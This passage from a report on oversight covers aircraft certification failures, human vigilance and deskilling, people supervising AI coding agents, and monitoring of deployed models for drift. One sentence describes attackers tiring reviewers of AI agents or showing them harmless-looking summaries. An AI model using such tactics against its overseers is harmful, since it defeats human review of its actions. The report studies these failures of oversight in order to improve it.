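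The aircraft also had a silent fault of the kind Nowlan and Heap described. Boeing had included an alert to light up when the two angle sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing employees knew this, and the company kept delivering the aircraft without telling airlines, pilots or the FAA. The Lion Air crew could not have known that the lack of an alert did not mean the sensors agreed. Boeing and the FAA did not regard the alert as critical to safety, and a working one might not have saved that flight. But the committee argues that a working alert could have revealed the bad sensor during the aircraft's previous flight and prompted mechanics to look for it.

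The case suggests that overseers of any automated system should decide in advance what happens to the system during a triggered review. If it keeps running by default, every delay in the review adds to the risk. Stopping it by default gives the people who want it running again a reason to finish the review quickly, though they may also press the reviewers to find nothing wrong.

### The door plug and the audits that followed

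On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that covers an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets, and someone had closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. Inspectors relied on a record of the opening to know that the closed plug needed checking, and nobody had made one.

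The FAA's immediate response was very different from its response in 2018. The next day it grounded 171 aircraft with the same plug and let each return to service only after an inspection. It then sent a team to audit Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems for six weeks. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 production checks and Spirit 7 of 13.

Auditors who arrive after an accident look where they expect trouble, so these results don't measure the usual state of the factory. They do show that it had many problems that years of routine oversight had not fixed. In June 2024 Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told a Senate committee that the agency had been too hands-off and had focused too much on auditing paperwork and too little on inspections. That October the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for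 finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were not effective.

In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to train and supervise its workers adequately, and named the FAA's surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause. Problems with how Boeing's workers recorded the removal of parts had come up repeatedly before the accident, but the FAA had dealt with them without recognising a pattern or making sure that Boeing fixed the underlying process. More frequent audits would have produced more findings, as at Silicon Valley Bank, but the FAA needed someone to review the existing findings together.

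The FAA has since put more inspectors on the factory floor. It also limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. Since September 2025 it has again let Boeing perform the final safety certification of some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. If the FAA compares how many defects each side finds, this arrangement could provide an ongoing test of Boeing's inspectors. Assigning the weeks at random would improve the test, because Boeing knows in advance which weeks are the FAA's.

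A broader change puts more of the routine work on companies. Large airlines already had to have a formal process for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the remedies work. In April 2024 the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended that requirement to more companies. According to AEA's *FAA expands applicability and revises SMS*, a summary from an aviation trade association, the rule now covers charter and air-tour operators and the main manufacturers. Existing companies generally have until May 2027 to comply. Unlike outside inspectors, a company's own staff can look for hazards every day. But the regulator then has to judge the process as well as the aircraft, and it could easily go back to auditing paperwork.

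## How overseers lose attention and skill when little happens

Every kind of review depends on a person who can notice a problem and deal with it, and that ability can decline when little happens. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave people the rest, along with the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People then face mainly the rare, hard cases, without the everyday work that used to keep them in practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this argument to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. They conclude that overseeing these agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires.

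At least four separate effects are involved, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Effect | What goes wrong | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | A watcher detects fewer signals as time on watch grows | An analyst watches live approval rates all afternoon |
| Missed rare targets | A searcher overlooks things that hardly ever appear | An auditor reads 300 files, nearly all of them sound |
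| Over-trust | A person stops checking a system that is usually right | A loan officer accepts whatever the program decides |
| Skill loss | A person gets worse at work the machine now does | Nobody has judged an application by hand for two years |

### Watching a quiet screen

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft were missing German submarines. Norman Mackworth began to study the problem in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his laboratory simulation, people watched a clock-like pointer move in steps and reported the occasional double step. The test lasted more than two hours, and even highly motivated people made mistakes, as *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report a robust decline in detection after the first half hour. This fall in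 the detection of rare signals as time on watch grows is called the *vigilance decrement*.

Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment with a similar clock, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the decline in detection. A watcher may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or may still notice possible signals but want stronger evidence before reporting one. Since the early 1960s, researchers have tried to separate these explanations by counting false alarms as well as correct detections. Experiments by Broadbent and Gregory suggested that watchers become more reluctant to report signals, while one by Jane Mackworth and Taylor suggested that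 they become less sensitive to them.

Klein and Feltmate stress a third possibility, that the watcher stops looking for part of the time. If she normally detects 80% of signals and gives a false alarm on 10% of other events, but daydreams through a quarter of her watch, those rates fall to 60% and 7.5%. The standard calculation then shows both lower sensitivity and greater reluctance to report, although neither changed while she was looking. The bank can make a reluctant analyst report more by telling her that false alarms don't matter, but that won't help an analyst who has stopped looking.

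It is unclear how far these results apply to real work. Some of the classic experiments used about 30 signals an hour, far more than most overseers see. Rarer signals might make attention worse, but real overseers can talk to colleagues and have more reason to care about the result. The signals in these tests were also brief, whereas *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a radiologist's image stays on the screen until she moves on. An auditor's file does too. The half-hour figure is a good reason not to make anyone watch a quiet screen all day, but it doesn't show how long an auditor can read files attentively.

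### Rare faults among sound cases

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have plenty of time to search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this with an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

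The effect also appears among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the same cancers in normal work than in the later session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts the miss rate in normal work at up to 30%. The radiologists presumably knew the later session was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

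People may miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner, demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, or look less at the features that would reveal one. Simple remedies have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only short periods in which targets were frequent and people got feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms.

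The auditor who draws 300 of the bank's files can expect about four wrong refusals, or just over 1%. If she misses 30% of them, she will find about three, which makes the fault even easier to mistake for ordinary error. Staff who check alerts have the same difficulty when nearly all the alerts are false.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied over-trust in 1993 with a simulated flying task. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's other systems, and they had to catch any fault it missed. After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, however, people caught the failures well in either case.

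Over-trust is therefore partly a way of dividing limited attention. People with other things to do give the least attention to whatever has caused them the least trouble. A loan officer who also has customers to see will probably check the program less than one whose only job is to check it.

Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that highly reliable AI agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. But greater reliability may still be worth it. If a program makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions and people catch 80% of them, 20 remain. If a better program makes ten errors and people catch only 30%, seven remain. The danger is greatest when the few remaining errors are much more harmful, or when managers assume that people still catch 80%.

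### Skills without practice

Airline pilots spend much of a flight supervising an autopilot. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental work of flying without automation, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. If loan officers are similar, they may remember the bank's procedure for a manual decision but have trouble judging an unusual income.

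Recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, in which some doctors now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres and counted only examinations done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months afterwards.

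*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this an early signal. Budzyń and colleagues did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so the season, a longer-term trend or a different mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

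| Doctors | Before AI | While using AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well in the last phase as in the first. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish estimate for adenomas was a 31% fall.

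The two studies addressed different questions, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did their unaided examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

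Overseers who work with automation every day and occasionally have to manage without it are more like the Polish doctors. Such overseers may lose skill, but the evidence for this is one short study without random assignment.

### People who supervise AI agents

Studies from 2026 show similar problems among people who supervise coding agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the checks despite a silent defect in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

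Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Their average confidence in 43 of their faulty solutions was about 4 out of 5, and they rated 34 of those 43 at 4 or 5. A supervisor's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the work is sound.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These samples are small, and the 11 tasks came from only six people. Averaged over all the task orders, detection was about the same before and after a visible failure. But if the pattern is real, an overseer who waits for alarms can't rely on one alarm to keep her alert until the next.

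The AI company Anthropic found that people were less likely to refuse a dangerous command later in a session. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before each action by default. In a test reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and one of the requests they saw was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

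The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was replacing these requests with an automated check. Even so, a miss rate of 83% near the start of a session is hard to explain by fatigue.

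Evidence from real projects covers a longer period but is harder to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell over the period.

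Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had learned that the code was good would still inspect it as closely as before. But better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on. The study did not measure the quality of the code, so it can't settle the question.

### Neglect or efficient supervision

According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

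Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Such supervision by exception is not necessarily careless. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The Decoder notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

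These users interrupt more often, so they are still watching some of the time. But part of the rise may come from approving fewer steps, since a user who can no longer refuse an action in advance has to interrupt it instead. People also interrupt only when they notice something, so we can learn little about silent faults from the interruption rate.

Whether this is neglect depends on the kind of mistake. If a mistake is obvious and easy to undo, approving every step wastes time. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its service for software developers appear irreversible. For silent defects, the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggests that many people check too little while believing they have checked enough. A company could find out how its own staff are doing by having an expert inspect a random sample of uninterrupted sessions and compare the faults that new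 and experienced users missed.

Automated filters can take over some of the monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. It also describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates that attackers may try to tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

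In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. The testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, or about 5%. Using both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A human approver added to an automated filter won't necessarily catch the mistakes that the filter misses.

### Boards and inspectorates that wait for incidents

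An inspectorate or board that acts only after incidents may also become less able to oversee. This is mostly inference, because all the experiments above tested individuals, and none compared organisations that review systems regularly with those that wait for incidents.

The most predictable loss is staff turnover. If a fifth of an inspectorate's staff leave each year, about half of those who handled one incident will still be there three years later, and a third after five years. Their contacts at the companies they oversee change jobs too. Those who remain may know the last failure in detail but not how the system normally looks, so they can't tell whether an odd figure in the next incident is a clue or has always been there. An inspectorate's budget is also easier to cut when it has little to do.

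The closest evidence comes from agencies that lost staff for reasons other than inactivity. When most of the supervisors of savings and loan associations in one US region resigned in 1983, the associations there took more risk. This shows that losing supervisors can lead to more risk-taking, but not that inactivity causes supervisors to leave.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) cite research concluding that company boards can't control, monitor and oversee all at once. A board that meets after incidents would therefore need someone else to follow the system between meetings. Passi and Singh, who observed a laboratory that tests AI agents, argue that overseers also need time, training and authority to act on what they find.

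Overseers who respond only to incidents can keep their skills if incidents are frequent enough. A large country has enough accidents to keep its national investigators in practice, but one company's AI incident board might wait years for a serious case. If several companies shared a team of investigators, the team would get more practice, although it would know each system less well.

### Planted faults

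Airports in many countries use software called Threat Image Projection so that screeners see rare targets more often. The software adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener spots it, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. US screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. One group also saw 50 planted displays with a T, spread throughout the task. The other group saw 50 extra displays in one block halfway through, half of which contained a T. The students learned the right answer after each extra display. Both groups found more of the Ts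 in the original 250 displays than they did without the extra displays, with few false alarms.

The benefit was narrow. When people had to look for both a T and an O, they improved more on whichever letter appeared more often in the planted displays. Eye-tracking showed that they looked more at items resembling the planted target but did not inspect more of each display. If a bank planted only cases of wrongly refused pensioners, its reviewers might therefore get better at finding those cases but no better at finding wrongly refused part-time workers.

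The experiment also used many planted targets. For the students who saw planted displays throughout the task, the share of displays with a target rose from 10% to 25%. A breast-screening service finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, so it would have to add about 330 planted cancers per 1,000 real mammograms to reach 25%. No service could do that, and a much smaller number may not help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each mammogram.

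There is a stronger case for using planted faults to measure how many faults a reviewer catches. If she catches 14 of 20, the bank can estimate that she catches about 70% of such faults, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 46% to 88%. If she also finds seven real faults, there were probably about ten in total. Without planted faults, a month with no findings could mean a sound program or an inattentive reviewer. The bank has to remove the planted decisions before they affect an applicant, and keep inventing new kinds so that reviewers don't learn to recognise the tests.

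### Breaks, rotation and practice

Good laboratory evidence supports short breaks for people who watch a live screen, but the case for rotating reviewers is weaker. Yu and colleagues recommend rotation, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest it to protect attention, but neither paper tested it. A fresh reviewer may be less tired and less used to approving things, but she encounters faults just as rarely. Frequent rotation could also leave nobody who knows what normal cases look like.

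A better display may not be enough either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Practising the underlying work looks more promising. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were small, and skilled programmers may differ from beginners in other ways, but the result suggests that overseers should keep practising the work as well as learning the tool.

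At the bank, loan officers could decide 20 randomly chosen applications a month before seeing the program's answer. The order matters because people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, as Mitchell and colleagues note. The exercise would keep officers in practice and show them ordinary cases, and the bank could use the disagreements as a small routine review of the program.

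However, adding ordinary cases may cause a reviewer to miss more faults. If half of her 20 monthly exceptions are real faults, adding 80 random files with no faults cuts the share of faults from 50% to 10%. The bank could have her review the exceptions and the random files in separate sessions, or add planted faults to the random files.

Drills can also test whether people know how to escalate a problem and switch the program off, much as engineers test a backup device that normally sits idle. Feedback after a drill may help. In the same programming experiment, people fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks. The researchers then showed them how their solutions had performed, and they fixed 51% in the next three. Some of that gain may have come from practice, and no one measured whether it lasted beyond the session.

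### When routine review becomes box-ticking

Routine review keeps people alert only if they actually examine something. Most scheduled reviews find no serious fault, so reviewers can start to miss problems and trust the system too much, as people watching a quiet alarm screen can. Reviewers also learn what happens after they report their findings, which gives them a reason to approve if an objection leads to a week of extra work and an approval leads to none.

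*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overloaded reviewers may stop scrutinising an agent's work long before they miss a failure. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person only to "check a box", with no real room for judgement. Knight Capital's annual reviews had a similar weakness, because some staff thought their job was to confirm that controls existed, not to evaluate them.

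The question reviewers are asked may affect how much attention they pay. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests to take an action but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans may need changing more often, but a plan also prompts the user to think about what should happen, while a permission request mainly delays the finished work.

Activity records are a poor way to check whether reviewers are thinking. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed one. They also took an average of 10.8 minutes per task, compared with 5.8 for those who missed the defect, though some of that time went to the repair. A bank that rewards auditors for the number of files they close would favour the faster ones. An auditor given one 40-hour week to review 300 files has eight minutes for each, even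 if the bank expects her to be thorough.

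## Rechecking a deployed model by date or on signs of change

Reviewers have to decide when to recheck a deployed model even if nobody has altered it. Its developers fitted it to past data, and the data or the world may since have changed in a way that makes it less accurate. Such a change is called *drift*.

### How an unchanged model gets worse

The bank's lending program uses past loans to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay. The applicants may change, for example if more people live on several part-time jobs. The link between an application and repayment may change too. When living costs rise, someone with the same income and debts as last year's applicants may be more likely to default. A credit agency may also start to record rent payments, which would change what a given score means.

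EuroSCORE is a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after a heart operation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance on about 317,000 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%. By the end, deaths had fallen to 2.8% but the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. A hospital with average results would then have appeared to have 63% fewer deaths than the model predicted.

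EuroSCORE still ranked patients about as well as before, giving higher risks to those who died than to those who survived. But its calibration, the match between predicted risks and actual rates, had worsened. Van Calster and colleagues note that calibration is usually more vulnerable to change than ranking. This matters at the bank because it approves everyone whose estimated risk is below a fixed limit, so the program could rank applicants correctly and still approve far too many or too few.

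A reviewer who checks only a model's ranking can miss growing errors in its forecasts. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) simulated five years of use of a model that forecasts how many beds a children's hospital in Perth, Australia, will need. Without retraining, the model's ranking score (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.85 in 2019 to 0.80 in 2024, while its average daily error grew from 2.7 beds to 10.6. The hospital admits about 38 children a day from its emergency department.

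A model can also make its own predictions inaccurate. If doctors give extra care to the patients it marks as high-risk and the care works, fewer of them die than the model predicted. If the model is then retrained on the new data, it may wrongly rate similar patients as low-risk.

### What each policy needs

To recheck a model by date, the overseer gathers recent cases whose outcomes are known, compares those outcomes with the model's predictions, and checks ranking, calibration and results for separate groups. She can then leave the model alone, recalibrate it (shift its predictions up or down without changing how it weighs the evidence), retrain it on newer data, or withdraw it. The developers of QRISK, which predicts heart disease, update it every year, according to *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*.

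To recheck a model on signs of change, its overseer chooses a statistic, a limit for that statistic, and the number of recent cases to measure it on. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes such a system for hospital patients with COVID-19. After every 500 patients, the system measured the model's calibration error over the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the error exceeded a limit.

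The limit determines both the number of false alarms and the delay. Suppose the bank approves 2,500 loans a month and 4% of them, or 100, default within a year. The default rate then rises to 5%.

| Alarm when a month's loans produce | False alarms at the old rate | Average wait after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 110 defaults | One every 6 months | 1.1 months |
| 120 defaults | One every 3 years | 1.4 months |
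| 130 defaults | One every 45 years | 3 months |

The bank needs a year to learn whether a borrower defaults, so it has to add 12 months to every wait in the table. With the middle limit, which looks like a good compromise, the trigger then reveals the change after about 13 months, while a yearly review of the same data reveals it after about 18 on average (12 for the outcomes and six for the date). If outcomes were immediate, the trigger would be about four times as fast as the yearly review.

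The bank could instead watch for missed payments in the first three months, which would be quicker but less reliable as a sign of default. It can't identify wrongful refusals from either figure, because refused applicants make no repayments.

Studies can hide the delay between a prediction and its outcome. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested quarterly updates of a model that predicts survival one year after a lung transplant. They updated the model with each quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's. In a real hospital, nobody would know the patients' outcomes for another year.

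### Dates and triggers compared

The most direct comparison favours fixed dates, under particular conditions. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations in which a model made a long series of predictions while the data changed. The model could retrain only a limited number of times, usually 5, 10 or 20. One policy spaced the retrainings evenly over time. Another retrained when recent errors passed a threshold, and a third used ADWIN, a standard drift detector that signals when the error rate has changed by more than chance would explain.

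For models that stayed frozen between retrainings, these were the shares of correct predictions in artificial data after the change began:

| Type of change | Fixed dates | Error threshold | Drift detector | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Back and forth | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The error threshold reacted to noise and used at least two-thirds of its retrainings before the change occurred. The drift detector triggered too rarely, using only 30% of its allowed retrainings under gradual change. When the data switched back and forth, the triggers did slightly better than retraining on fixed dates, but the difference was not statistically significant.

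The threshold policy did poorly largely because false alarms used up its fixed budget. When retraining was quick, the budget was often gone before an abrupt change came, and the model was right only 49% of the time afterwards. When retraining was slow, the policy couldn't start another round until the last had finished, and accuracy rose to 72%, about the same as with fixed dates. A minimum gap between triggered reviews might likewise keep false alarms from using up an audit team's hours.

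Dasari also tested records from LendingClub, a US online lender. Retraining on fixed dates again did best, with 70.4% correct predictions, compared with 69.2% for the drift detector and 66.7% for the threshold. This evidence is limited because Dasari added artificial drift to the records and used only three versions of the data. All the simulations also assumed that outcomes are known immediately. Late outcomes would slow the triggers, but would also leave scheduled retraining with older data.

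For models that learned a little from every new case, the choice of policy made no practical difference. This result may not extend beyond the simple linear model in the study. A bank also could not easily use a model that learns this way if it had to wait a year for each outcome.

Instead of setting a budget for retraining, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, added the cost of retraining to the cost of errors across seven datasets. On electricity price data, one version of the drift detector ADWIN retrained once on average, whether the cost of retraining was low or high. With perfect foresight, the best choice was five or six retrainings when the cost was low and none when it was high. A drift detector can detect that the data have changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change is worth acting on.

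Regol and colleagues' own method forecasts how much more accurate a new model would be and retrains if the gain seems worth the cost. It had the lowest total cost on six of the seven datasets. Their results also complicate Dasari's, because ADWIN at its stricter setting beat a periodic schedule on six of the seven, mostly by small margins. The schedule's frequency was based on a short record of past data, so it may have been poorly chosen. Neither dates nor triggers work better in general, and the result depends on how well someone has set the interval or the limit.

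Clinical studies are also mixed. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarises work by Davis and colleagues on a model that predicted kidney injury after a heart procedure among US veterans. Over six years, a monitoring system retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. The monitored model's predictions matched actual rates better than those of a model retrained every year. There were 1% more injuries than the monitored model predicted, and 6% fewer than the yearly one did.

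Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, also found that triggered updates worked better than updates at fixed intervals. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to predict deaths within two weeks. Their headline result, that triggered updating raised the ranking score by 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic, is hard to believe. The score can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing.

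In the lung transplant study, by contrast, scheduled recalibration did best. Schnellinger and colleagues compared it with a procedure that tested the model each quarter and updated it only if the tests supported a change. This procedure needed half as many updates but made the model's predictions slightly less accurate. When the interval was two years instead of a quarter, the difference almost disappeared.

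### When updating does harm

How Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model mattered more than the rule for when to update it. Refitting the whole model every quarter gave predictions no more accurate overall than never updating it, because each quarter's patients included only about 60 deaths. Recalibration needed less data because it changed only one or two numbers.

Other studies also found that updating can make a model worse. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* reports that a score refitted on 250 teenagers ranked them less well than the original did, since typically only 19 to 27 of them had attempted suicide. In a simulation without drift, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that updating moved calibration further from its ideal values. A model may also drift too little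 in a year to need correcting. In *Machine learning and clinician predictions of antibiotic resistance in Enterobacterales bloodstream infections*, retraining made little difference to models of antibiotic resistance.

As with on-condition maintenance of aircraft, the safer policy is to schedule the check and let its result decide whether to update the model.

How often to check depends partly on how quickly outcomes arrive. The children's hospital in Perth learns within a day or so whether it has admitted a child, so it could retrain very often. Williams and colleagues tried intervals from a week to three years:

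| Retraining interval | Average daily error |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.6 beds |
| Monthly | 2.7 beds |
| Yearly | 4.1 beds |
| Every three years | 5.9 beds |
| Never | 7.7 beds |

Monthly retraining was about as good as weekly and took a quarter of the computing. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) report that half-yearly retraining was as good as quarterly at another hospital in the Perth area. Errors there grew over six years even with retraining, perhaps because each new version still learned mostly from old data.

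Nearly all this evidence comes from replaying old records. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes that only a few recent reports describe monitoring of clinical AI in actual use. A simulation can retrain a model in one step, but in a hospital someone has to read the alarm, approve the update and install it.

### When the inputs change but accuracy does not

Overseers who can't wait for outcomes often monitor a model's inputs instead. They compare this month's applications or X-rays with a reference set and raise an alarm if the two differ by more than chance would explain. This can detect a change in the inputs, but it doesn't show whether the model has become less accurate.

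Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested drift detection on 239,235 chest X-rays from an Ontario hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. A detector that combined the images with the model's outputs flagged the first wave after a delay, but the model's ranking score for its 14 target conditions hardly changed. The alarm correctly indicated that the patients had changed, which may be worth knowing when a model with no category for COVID-19 is being used on X-rays of people who have it. But it did not show that the model had become worse at its existing task.

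The detector also needed many images. In one test, Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of male patients. With 4,000 images the detector detected a 40% increase, but with 500 it detected no change. A large hospital may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, while a small one may need months, so monitoring inputs isn't always fast.

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the internal numbers that two X-ray models use to represent an image, in ways that mathematically could not affect the models' outputs. A monitor of the internal numbers raised a false alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. When they altered the images themselves, for example by blurring them or changing their brightness, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

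Watching the outputs is also an incomplete solution. In the same study, the average change in output probabilities was the best guide to one measure of harm, the error in the predicted probabilities, but a monitor of the internal numbers was the best guide to loss of ranking ability. Both models had also fallen short of the quality standard that Badea and colleagues set beforehand, so the study is more useful for learning how to test monitors than for deciding which one a hospital should buy.

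Financial data can cause the same kind of false alarm. Dasari examined 590,000 card transactions and found a clear shift in 190 of 428 input variables, but no consistent loss of accuracy in detecting fraud. Because fraud is rare, the error rate also fluctuated, and in 51 of 54 trial settings ADWIN used up its retraining budget on false alarms.

The reverse case is more dangerous. If living costs rise, the bank's applications may look the same as last year's while more borrowers default. A monitor that checks only applications will not raise an alert, and a monitor of the program's outputs may not either, because the same applications produce the same scores. The bank can detect this fault only by tracking whether borrowers repay.

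Averages can hide a fault that affects one group, even when outcomes are available. The 60 part-time workers whom the program wrongly refuses each month are 6% of their group but only 1.4% of all applicants. According to *Emerging algorithmic bias*, current practice is to monitor and update clinical models for the whole patient population, so a model could get worse for one group without setting off an alarm.

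An input alarm is therefore a better reason to check the model than to retrain it. Kore and colleagues suggest using one to decide when to pay experts to label new cases. At the bank, a sudden change in applications could prompt the auditor to decide 300 files again by hand, which would show within weeks whether the program's decisions still made sense. The bank would still need a scheduled check of outcomes to catch changes that don't affect the inputs.

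### Bank models after April 2026

US bank supervisors used to recommend that banks review each model at least once a year, and more often if warranted, to determine whether it was working as intended and whether the existing checks were sufficient. Their 2011 guidance did not require banks to repeat the full validation every year. It also called for continuing monitoring and for validation of significant changes, so it combined a maximum interval between reviews with triggers.

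The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the earlier guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new guidance, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) summarises, still covers validating models, monitoring them and comparing their predictions with outcomes. But it asks banks to match their effort to the risk of their models and sets no prescriptive requirements. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank for not following it. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that they did not have to validate models every year.

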